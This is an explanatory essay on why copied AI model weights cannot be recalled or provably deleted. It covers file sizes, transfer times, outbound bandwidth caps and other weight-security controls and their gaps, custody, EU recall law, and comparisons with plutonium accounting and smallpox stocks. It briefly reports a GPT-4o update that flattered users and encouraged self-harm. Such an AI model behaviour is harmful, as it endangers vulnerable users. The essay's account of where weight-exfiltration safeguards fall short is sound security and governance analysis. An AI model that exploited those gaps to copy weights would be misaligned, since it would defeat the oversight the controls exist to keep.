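# Copied model weights: why they cannot be recalled and what deletion can achieve

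## What a file of model weights is and how it is copied

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquires during training. A developer stores them in files, and anyone who has those files, a modest amount of code and suitable computer chips can run the model. Training a leading model takes months of computation in very large data centres, but copying its weights takes minutes or hours and leaves the original unchanged.

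The difference matters because people sometimes want to undo the training of a model. A safety test may reveal a dangerous ability after training has finished, or a court may find that the developer had no right to the data. Switching off a public service is easy. Getting rid of the model is harder, because any remaining copy of the file works as well as the first, and a developer who says that no copies remain has to prove it. Whether anyone can reverse a decision to train therefore depends on who holds copies and what evidence could establish who does.

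### From training run to file

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication and addition of the form y = Wx + b, where x is an incoming list, W is a large grid of learned numbers called weights, and b is a list of further learned numbers called biases. People usually count the biases among the weights, as RAND (2024), a US research organisation, does in its study of how to protect them. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

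Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training software feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text and measures how badly it predicted each next token, which gives a single number called the loss, L. For every weight w the software then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction:

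w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this with fresh text until the developer stops the run. Later stages of training apply the same kind of adjustment to other material, such as sample conversations, so that the model follows instructions and declines certain requests. Training changes the values of the numbers in the file but not how many there are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that recent training runs of leading language models used around 10²⁶ elementary calculations on hundreds of thousands of chips. If every person on Earth did one such calculation a second, a single run would take about 400 million years.

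An engineer cannot open the file, find the lines that hold a particular skill and delete them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. Reversing the spread of a model therefore depends mostly on whether whole files can be recalled or deleted.

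Developers usually have more than one file of a model's weights. The training software saves the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure does not lose weeks of work, and developers often keep several versions from the later stages too. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint made for resuming training commonly holds extra figures for each weight, which the software uses to choose its next step, and it can be several times as large as the file needed to run the model. These extra figures matter little to whether copying can be reversed, because someone who keeps a late checkpoint has a working model, or something close to one, even without them.

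To run a model, its holder needs the architecture, software and hardware as well as the weights. The architecture is the plan that fixes how many layers there are, how large each grid is and the order of the operations. The software carries out that plan, and the hardware is normally accelerators, which are chips built to do many multiplications at once. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much less information, many more employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call a release "open" publish the weights but keep back other components, such as the training data. Rebuilding the model from scratch requires the data and the training code, but someone who already has the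 weights does not need to rebuild it.

The hardware to run the model costs real money, though little compared with training. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator of the mid-2020s, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 2,000 gigabytes of weights needs at least 25 of them, plus more for working space. At roughly $2 an hour per chip, the rental price Epoch AI used in a 2025 estimate, 25 chips cost about $50 an hour, which a private individual could pay for an afternoon and a company or criminal group could pay indefinitely.

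### Size, time and price

The size of a weights file follows from two quantities:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Whoever holds the file can shrink it by rounding every number to 8 or 4 bits, a process known as quantisation. This lowers the model's quality, often only slightly. A model with one trillion parameters occupies 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

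Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish parameter counts. RAND assumed in 2024 that such models reached terabytes in size and would grow substantially. One outside guess, in the 2026 LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, links Anthropic's Mythos 5 to a hypothetical model of ten trillion parameters, which would take up 20 TB at 16 bits per parameter. Everything below is proportional to size, so the trillion-parameter case can easily be scaled up or down.

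The time a transfer takes is the file's size divided by the bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data. Bandwidth is measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a 2 TB file is 16 trillion bits. Transferring it over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

| Storage format | File size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
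| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| 8 bits per parameter | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |

These figures assume one trillion parameters and an ideal connection; real connections are somewhat slower. Ten gigabits per second is ordinary inside a data centre, and many homes have 100 megabits per second or more. Even the hypothetical 20 TB file would take about four and a half hours to transfer over the fastest of the three links and under three weeks over the slowest.

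Storage is cheap too, although its price has risen sharply. A 24 TB Seagate hard drive cost between $249 and $299 for most of 2025 and $389 in January 2026, according to Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months*, which attributes the rise mainly to demand from large cloud companies. Tom's Hardware put the same drive at $500 that winter. By September 2026, Gear Live (2026) was reporting a 4 TB drive at $240, or $60 per terabyte, though this figure is not strictly comparable because small drives cost more per terabyte than large ones. Even at that price, the highest per terabyte of these, the space for a 2 TB file costs $120, compared with about $25 at 2025 prices.

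Making the file is expensive by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. It calculated this in two ways. The first multiplies 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The second adds the electricity bill to the share of the chips' value that the run used up. Both use the same count of chip hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement supports the estimate less than agreement between independent methods would. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest training run it knew of, though developers may well have done larger ones without disclosing them.

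With these numbers, training cost about four million times as much as the disk space for a copy. Even if that ratio is off by a factor of ten, the disk space would still cost a tiny fraction of what training did.

The final training run is also only part of what a developer pays for. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate the share spent on final runs at roughly 23% and 12%. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Whoever copies the finished weights benefits from that work without paying for it.

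### Why a copy leaves no gap

A computer copies a file by reading its bits and writing the same bits somewhere else. This leaves the original unchanged. Software can check that the two files match by computing a short fingerprint of each, called a hash. Files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A copy of a copy is just as exact, so the last holder in a long chain of copies has the same model as the developer.

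A developer cannot detect that someone has copied a file of model weights by taking inventory, because the right number of files will still be there, each with the right size and hash. Theft of physical goods, by contrast, leaves a shortage that somebody can find. A warehouse manager counts boxes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the nuclear material they measure at a plant with the plant's records.

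Copying leaves traces only outside the file. A transfer of terabytes occupies a connection for some time, and a storage system can log which account opened which file. These traces arise only during the copying, and only on machines set up to record them. If no record exists, studying the weights later will not reveal that they were copied. Even a recorded access does not stand out by itself, because developers constantly read and copy their own weights. Every additional server that answers customers has to load them, so an unauthorized copy is one among a great many legitimate ones.

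Hashes are of limited help in finding stray copies. They identify only exact duplicates, and only on machines the searcher has permission to inspect. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, or training the model a little further on new data, changes the file's hash but leaves the model's abilities much the same.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

A developer cannot tell from the file afterwards that it has been copied, so it is important to slow the copying while it is under way. This is possible because the weights are large. RAND gives their size as a reason why unauthorised duplication of leading models should be easier to monitor or prevent than the theft of smaller secrets.

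In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described how it was limiting the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. The limit was one of more than 100 security controls in ASL-3, a stricter tier of protection that the company had just applied to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The tier is part of Anthropic's scaling policy, a set of commitments that ties safeguards to a model's abilities. Most of the controls were established practice in companies that take security seriously, but Anthropic singled out the rate limit as more particular to weights. Anyone trying to move the weights out would have to do so slowly or use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block.

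The arithmetic in the previous table can also be used to set a speed limit. To make a 2 TB file take 30 days to transfer, a developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 6 megabits per second. A commercial service could still send many answers at that rate, because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. At around four bytes per token, the connection would carry nearly 200,000 tokens of plain text every second, leaving aside images and the overhead of network protocols. These figures are only illustrative, and a real service has plenty of other traffic, but they show why a limit on outgoing data can hamper the copying of weights much more than the sale of answers. RAND similarly observes that most uses of a model do not require anyone to have free read access to the full weights, so a developer can place them behind interfaces that return results and resist copying.

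It is harder to judge how much protection the cap gave in practice, since the evidence is the company's own description. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the longer report behind the announcement, calls the controls preliminary and experimental. The company expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected removal very difficult "over time", which implies that it had not reached them yet. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Its list of remaining work included reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways to bypass them. The ASL-3 tier as a whole was not designed to stop state attackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

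A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Other measures have to cover that route. Anthropic lists several, including physical security and a rule that employees who want access to the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their permission then expires automatically. All of these measures, including the traffic cap, act before or during copying, so they have no effect on a complete copy that already exists elsewhere.

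### Withdrawing access, recall and destruction

"Pulling" a model can mean any of three things. Withdrawing access means no longer letting others use the model while its weights still exist. Recall means retrieving or disabling copies that others hold. Destruction means leaving no recoverable copy anywhere.

Developers ordinarily withdraw a model by ending access to it, which works well if the model runs only on their own servers. Casper and colleagues give the example of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and users lost access to the faulty one. OpenAI did not have to delete anything to do this, and a developer can restore a withdrawn model at any time.

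The EU's AI Act distinguishes between "withdrawal" and "recall", as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Withdrawal covers any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers any measure that aims, after deployers have received a system, to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. The wording of both definitions is unchanged in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments.

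These definitions resemble those for ordinary products, and they fit weights imperfectly. Unlike someone who returns a faulty toaster, a customer who sends back a file still has it unless they also delete it, so "return to the provider" achieves nothing by itself. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall that retrieves very little is still legally a recall. The term "deployer" also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as hobbyists who run downloaded weights at home.

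That list has no separate definition of destruction. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to mitigate a serious systemic risk. The article does not name destruction or deletion among these powers, though one could argue that deletion is such a measure.

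### Who holds the copies

Custody determines which of these reversals a developer can make. A custodian is any person or organisation that holds a copy of the weights. A copy is out of custody when the developer does not know who holds it or cannot compel the holder to delete it. Four situations cover most of what happens to a model after training.

| Who holds the weights | Withdrawing access | Recall | Destruction |
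|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Yes | No outside copies to recall | Possible if the developer finds every copy it has |
| Several known custodians | Yes, if all of them comply | Possible as far as contracts, law or technical controls reach | Possible if every custodian finds and deletes every copy |
| An unknown holder as well | Only for the developer's own service and its partners' | Not unless someone identifies the holder | Not for the unknown holder's copy |
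| The public | Only for services and download pages that the developer controls | No reliable method | No |

A developer that holds the only copies of a model's weights has the best chance of deleting them all. It can stop the service within minutes and doesn't need anyone else's consent to delete the weights. But it must know its own storage well enough to find every checkpoint, backup and forgotten duplicate, which is a very large task. Confirming the deletion is harder for an outsider, who can inspect an empty disk but can't infer from it that no other disk holds a copy.

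The number of known custodians grows in the normal course of business. For instance, developers sell access to their models through cloud companies, and the weights may then be stored in data centres that the developer does not run. Anthropic requires partners who host its models to apply security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs and approval of access. Such terms give a developer some control over the copies, and a contract can also require deletion. But even if every custodian cooperates, complete deletion becomes less likely as their number grows. If each of ten custodians has a 95% chance of finding and erasing everything it holds, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

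If the holder of a copy is unknown, the developer and the courts have nobody to send a demand to. If the developer deletes all its own copies, it loses the model while the thief keeps it. Recall might become possible again if investigators identify the thief, but the thief may have already passed the file on, and handing over one disk doesn't prove that there are no other copies.

Publication removes even that possibility, because in an open-weight release the developer puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download and run. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not take back and that had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. They grant that ending service for a model can make it much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Many open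 models are also smaller, which makes them easier to copy. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in about an hour and twenty minutes. Licences do little to control how copies are used. Özcan and colleagues, who write that open-weight models have "no undo button", cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

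A single transfer can move a model from the top row of the table to any lower row. The model can return to the top only if every outside holder deletes its copies and the developer knows that they have. A developer that has not noticed a theft of its weights (the third row) sees exactly what a sole custodian (the first row) sees, because copying leaves the original in place. If that developer deletes every file it owns and announces in good faith that the model no longer exists, the announcement will be false. Whether a model in the first two rows can be destroyed therefore depends partly on how thoroughly files can be deleted and partly on whether any record can show that no copy left earlier.

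## How control of fissile material and pathogen stocks differs from control of weights

Fissile material is the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, and pathogens are microbes that cause disease. Inspectors of both need to know whether any material has left its custodian and whether a stock reported as destroyed is really gone. Nuclear inspectors can partly answer these questions by measuring, because plutonium that leaves a plant is no longer in it. Measuring doesn't answer them for pathogens, because a thief can take a trace of a culture and grow more. AI developers face a problem closer to the one with pathogens.

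### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Countries that accept these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep a national system of accounts, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008).

To judge how large a loss would matter, IAEA inspectors use a threshold called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. In the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, it is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope.

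The operator of a plant measures its stock, records everything that comes in or goes out, and measures the stock again at the end of the period, which is usually a year. The difference between what the records imply and what the operator finds is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is the total of all increases, Y is the total of all decreases, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should end the year with 500 kg. If the operator finds only 492 kg, the MUF is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. IAEA inspectors examine the records and take their own measurements so they do not depend on the operator's word.

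The meaning of a MUF of 8 kg depends on the form of the material. Some plants hold it only as separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. Their MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Other plants handle the material in bulk, as liquids and powders. The IAEA expects the MUF of a bulk plant to differ slightly from zero, because every measurement has some error and processing makes exact accounting difficult. The MUF can even be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

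### How much plutonium can go missing unnoticed

The method is less reliable at bulk plants. The IAEA's benchmark for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel is a measurement error of 1% (one standard deviation). At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity.

If inspectors raised an alarm whenever the MUF exceeded 8 kg, they would do so in nearly half of all years in which nothing was missing. To keep false alarms down to 5%, they would have to set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. The theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives:

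detectable loss = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 how much plutonium could go missing from the Rokkasho plant in Japan without being reliably detected. His result was 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Measuring the stock more often helps, because less material passes through the plant between inventories. With monthly inventories, the same formula gives about 22 kg, which is still nearly enough for three bombs.

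Someone who knows the size of the error in the accounts can hide a theft smaller than that error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) and lists it among the known ways of concealing a theft, along with falsified records and dummy fuel assemblies. Partly for this reason, inspectors also use seals, surveillance equipment and environmental samples, which might catch a theft that the accounts would miss.

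Discrepancies at working plants have been far larger than 8 kg. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the estimated amount shipped to it. A few months later Japan put the unexplained part at 59 kg and attributed the rest to waste, metal fuel casings and radioactive decay. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the plutonium industry, doubted that anyone could know these figures so precisely.

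Even so, operators have been able to track down missing plutonium, because it still has to be somewhere. At a fuel factory on the same site, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, and the operator believed that powder had stuck inside its equipment. It eventually shut the factory, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and reduced the figure to below 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in Britain, about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a broken pipe over several months in 2004 and 2005. Staff noticed the loss by comparing the amounts shipped and received, before any safety instrument had alerted the operator.

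### The same equation applied to weights

A file of model weights is a countable item, like a nuclear fuel assembly, and material accounting works best for such items. Suppose a developer begins the year with one file, acquires none, deletes none and ends the year with one. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0. If an intruder copied the file in June, the MUF would still be zero, because copying changes none of the four terms.

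More precise instruments would reveal a small theft that an inspector of a bulk plutonium plant now misses. They would not help with model weights, because a developer's inventory can already be exact and still not show that someone has copied the weights. The accounts also balance after a deletion. If the developer erases its only recorded file, removals (Y) become 1 and the ending inventory (PE) becomes 0, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero whether or not someone else has the model.

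Nuclear inspectors also have more time to discover a theft before the stolen material can be used. The IAEA estimates how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that the necessary facilities are ready. Plutonium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium oxide one to three weeks, and plutonium still inside spent fuel one to three months. Uranium enriched to less than 20% would take three to twelve months. Inspectors plan their visits around these estimates to try to discover a theft while governments can still act. Weights need no conversion, so a thief with suitable chips ready can run the model as soon as the transfer finishes. An inspection a month later may help catch the thief but will not prevent the first use.

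### Why microbiologists stopped trusting the vial count

Laboratories that keep dangerous microbes have a similar problem with inventories. US rules require them to keep a current inventory of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed these rules in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). The report recommended that regulators stop requiring laboratories to count vials of living agents, except for shipments between sites.

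The Council concluded that counting vials of microorganisms was worse than useless because it gave people a false sense of security. A single microorganism can be enough to start a new culture, so a thief needs only an undetectable amount from one vial to grow a large volume within hours or a day, and the number of vials in the freezer stays the same. The Council did not extend this advice to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. A toxin cannot reproduce, so a record of its quantity is still informative.

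The Council recommended controlling access instead of counting. It advised laboratories to record which agents they have, where they keep them, who can reach them and when, and what they intend to do with them. This advice applies almost unchanged to weights, and AI developers use similar approvals and logs. In both cases, access records show who had the opportunity to take a sample or copy the weights, but they do not prevent someone with permission from doing so.

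### The smallpox stocks and the forgotten vials

Smallpox is the clearest case of an attempt to reduce a pathogen to a few known stocks and then destroy it. The disease, caused by the variola virus, killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, estimates that it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to one of two official repositories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state research centre in Novosibirsk, Russia. According to Inglesby, no other pathogen is under such restrictive international oversight, and anyone who wants to study the live virus needs approval from a WHO committee.

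The two repositories were meant to be temporary. The WHO first scheduled the destruction of their stocks for 1993, but the United States and other developed countries wanted the virus for research and had the date postponed, as The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* recounts. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member countries vote, chose June 1999, but that date also passed. In 2011 the Assembly could not agree on a plan, backed by the United States and Russia, to set a date for destruction in 2016. The Assembly would return to the matter in three years, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*.

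The smallpox virus stocks still exist. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page records that in 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping them for research on smallpox preparedness and on mpox, a related disease, and that it plans to review the question in 2029, or sooner if necessary. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta repository in April and May 2026 and found nothing that required immediate correction. Although there were only two custodians, both known, the case shows that a custodian that considers a stock useful can find reasons to keep it for decades after agreeing in principle to destroy it.

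There was also a third stock that nobody knew about. On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found 12 cardboard boxes belonging to somebody else while clearing out a shared cold room at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move. The boxes contained 327 glass vials. Six were labelled as variola or a milder form of it, and tests confirmed the virus. According to the agency's own review, FDA (2016), the labels dated from between about 1946 and 1964. The building went up in 1968, so someone must have brought the vials from elsewhere. The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

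The FDA had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when the WHO collected the world's samples, or in 2003, when the rules on select agents took effect. A panel of outside experts found further causes: no one was responsible for everything in the cold room, and neither institution had a policy for materials that departing staff left behind (presentation by the panel's chair, Bernard, in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*). The panel could not establish who had owned the vials or how they had got there, though it saw no sign of bad intent.

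For 34 years, the official list of places that held smallpox was wrong, although nobody had stolen anything or lied. If the two repositories had destroyed their stocks in June 1999 as planned, the WHO could have announced in good faith that the virus no longer existed while six vials sat in a cardboard box in Bethesda. A developer that deletes a model could make the same mistake if a former employee left a checkpoint in a shared storage folder. The vials were easier to find than a checkpoint would be, because officials could look for physical objects and someone emptying the room was bound to come across them.

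### A virus from published data

A further difficulty emerged in January 2018, when Noyce, Lederman and Evans (2018) reported in *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* that they had made live horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not cause disease in humans. The only known specimen was unavailable to them, so they had the DNA made to order from the virus's published genetic sequence. Their aim was a safer smallpox vaccine.

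Inglesby objected that the work offered a way around the two-repository system, since a group that could build smallpox would not need to get it from Atlanta or Novosibirsk. He also argued that the experiment had been unnecessary, because the CDC later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain. Some virologists did not consider the paper a great technical advance. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the US government and DNA synthesis companies took it seriously enough to consider how to strengthen their screening of customers' orders.

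Destroying the official stocks would still remove the risk of a theft or an accident at the two sites, but since the synthesis it would no longer put the virus permanently out of reach, because the sequence is public and nobody can recall it. Control now also has to cover the step from the sequence to a living virus, which requires skilled people, a laboratory and made-to-order DNA.

### Plutonium, pathogens and weights compared

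Pathogens are more like weights than plutonium is in the ways that matter most for custody. A thief can take enough to start a new stock without visibly depleting the original, and a custodian who destroys every known sample cannot be sure that no others exist. A capable laboratory can make some viruses from a data file of their genetic sequence.

| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Pathogens | Model weights |
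|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | A theft leaves less behind | A thief can take a trace and grow more | A copy leaves the original whole |
| Cost of copying | No copying is possible; every kilogram requires expensive industrial production | Fairly low for trained people with a laboratory | Disk space, plus minutes or hours of transfer |
| Detectability | Radiation detectors can often find it at some distance | No detection at a distance with the technology of 2009 | No physical signal; network traffic and logs only while the copying happens |
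| Decay | Very slow: half of any plutonium-239 remains after about 24,000 years | Microbes die without suitable storage, but some last for decades when frozen or dried | None in the file; the holder can replace an ageing disk |
| Facilities needed for use | A workshop for the metal parts and the rest of a weapon | A laboratory to grow the microbe, but nothing further for an infection to spread | Accelerators and electricity |
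| Rebuilding after destruction | Reactors or enrichment plants can make more | Most survive in nature, and laboratories can make some viruses from sequence data | A new training run, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |

The cost and detection entries for nuclear materials and pathogens draw on a comparison by the National Research Council. According to the same comparison, heat can kill a culture completely, whereas no comparable treatment makes plutonium harmless. A custodian can get rid of a known copy of a model quickly and cheaply, as with a known vial. But a file has no protection like that of spent nuclear fuel, which is so radioactive that a thief without shielding would soon receive a lethal dose.

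Rebuilding is the only point of comparison on which weights might be easier to eliminate than a virus. The horsepox sequence is about 212,000 letters long and fits in a small text file. No comparably short file can reproduce a large model exactly, because the shortest one that can is the weights file itself, perhaps somewhat compressed. This difference matters only if every copy of the weights is gone. The developer would then have to train again, and would probably get a model with similar abilities but different weights. Some of the skill needed for training could also be lost if nobody practised it, as people have argued about the design of nuclear weapons.

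### Differences that make weights easier to control

Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable hardware, so finding a disk that holds them is harmless, whereas a broken vial of smallpox might infect whoever finds it. An infection also spreads unintentionally through ordinary contact, and one release can grow into an epidemic. Weights published by mistake spread further only when a person or a program copies them.

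Weights also need hardware to run, and because chips are physical objects, inspectors can account for them somewhat as they do nuclear material. A stolen accelerator leaves an empty slot, and the few companies that make the most advanced chips can count how many they sell. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) bases its case for regulating AI through hardware on this contrast between physical chips and intangible data and algorithms.

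Controls on hardware can restrict who makes new models, or who runs a stolen one on a large scale, much better than they can stop the holder of a copy from running it at all. A leading training run occupies a very large number of chips for months, so a government that tracks chips has a fair chance of noticing. A large model can run on 25 or so accelerators, which would fit in a few cabinets, and many organisations own or rent that many for ordinary reasons.

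### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Supporters of the comparison mainly cite the scale of the possible harm, the mix of civil and military uses, and the rivalry between great powers. In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body like the IAEA. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction to suggest that rival states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

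Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, that private companies rather than governments lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers, whereas few people disagreed about the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima. Ian Stewart, one of the critics Hatz cites, objected to the IAEA as a model partly because AI is digital and hard to detect. His objection bears most directly on weights, as the accountancy equation shows.

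Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Even if the two technologies are not alike, nuclear history can supply concepts, show which approaches failed, and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but it does not support copying the IAEA's methods, which many of the researchers in the review caution against.

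Supporters of the nuclear comparison sometimes concede the point about copying. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences "rather than physics", and notes that models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Sastry and colleagues, who compare chips with uranium, recognise that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Mauricio Baker, who has studied how nuclear treaties are verified, is more hopeful about checking agreements on AI, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips. These positions are compatible, because inspectors who count chips might verify that nobody is training a forbidden model and still be unable to find a copy of one that already exists.

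Biology is less prominent in this debate, though some writers on arms control for AI draw on the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels, including ASL-3, on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The comparison works for storage, since both schemes match the strictness of containment to the danger of what is inside. It works less well after an escape, because vaccines and quarantine can slow an epidemic, but no equivalent measure works on copied weights on a stranger's disk.

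The closest nuclear parallel to the theft of weights may be the Soviet theft of secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In a 2022 study summarised by Hatz, Toby Ord examined this espionage and concluded that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, where the project designed its weapons. Guards have a better chance of stopping a bulky weights file than an idea. But the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and build its own bomb after obtaining the secrets, whereas a spy who gets the weights out has the finished model.

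## Deleting every copy a developer holds, including checkpoints and backups

Weights can be hard for a developer to delete even if nobody has stolen them. Engineers save and move the weights many times while they train, test and run a model, and their storage systems make further copies automatically. To delete the weights completely, the developer has to erase every copy and leave nothing on the disks that a skilled person could recover.

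### Copies made during training

Large training runs fail often, and each failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Meta reported 419 failures while training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would mean repeating an average of 4,096 chip-hours of work, and all the failures together would cost up to $15 million.

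Saving has a cost too, because training slows or pauses during a save. Engineers often balance the two costs with the Young–Daly formula:

T = √(2δM)

A formula gives the best interval between checkpoints (T) from the time each save takes (δ) and the average time between failures (M). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the team training Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, used this formula and saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives an equivalent formula for Ling-1T, a model with one trillion parameters, and gives its interval as 48 minutes. That makes 30 checkpoints a day, which take up at least 60 TB at 2 TB of weights each.

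*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measures the effect of such a schedule on storage over 55 days in which the Korean company Upstage trained its Solar Open model on 480 chips. The run produced 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each, and the data in storage grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. All 523 would need about 680 TB, more than the roughly 510 TB of growth, so either the team deleted some files or the storage system compressed them.

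For most of that run, the team saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, about three times the interval the formula recommends. Saving at the recommended interval would have produced roughly 1,500 checkpoints, or 2,000 TB, but the system had only about 1,800 TB free. A developer that follows the formula may therefore have to delete old checkpoints continually, and any list of the remaining ones soon goes out of date.

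Teams also differ in how many checkpoints they keep. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about the later stages of training, recommends a setting that keeps only two. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech recognition project in which the number varied from run to run. The team released the checkpoint that made the fewest errors, which was not necessarily the newest, so someone looking only for the latest file could miss the most valuable one. Researchers who study how abilities develop want long series of checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints of one open model, OLMo 3, and 27 of another, Pythia.

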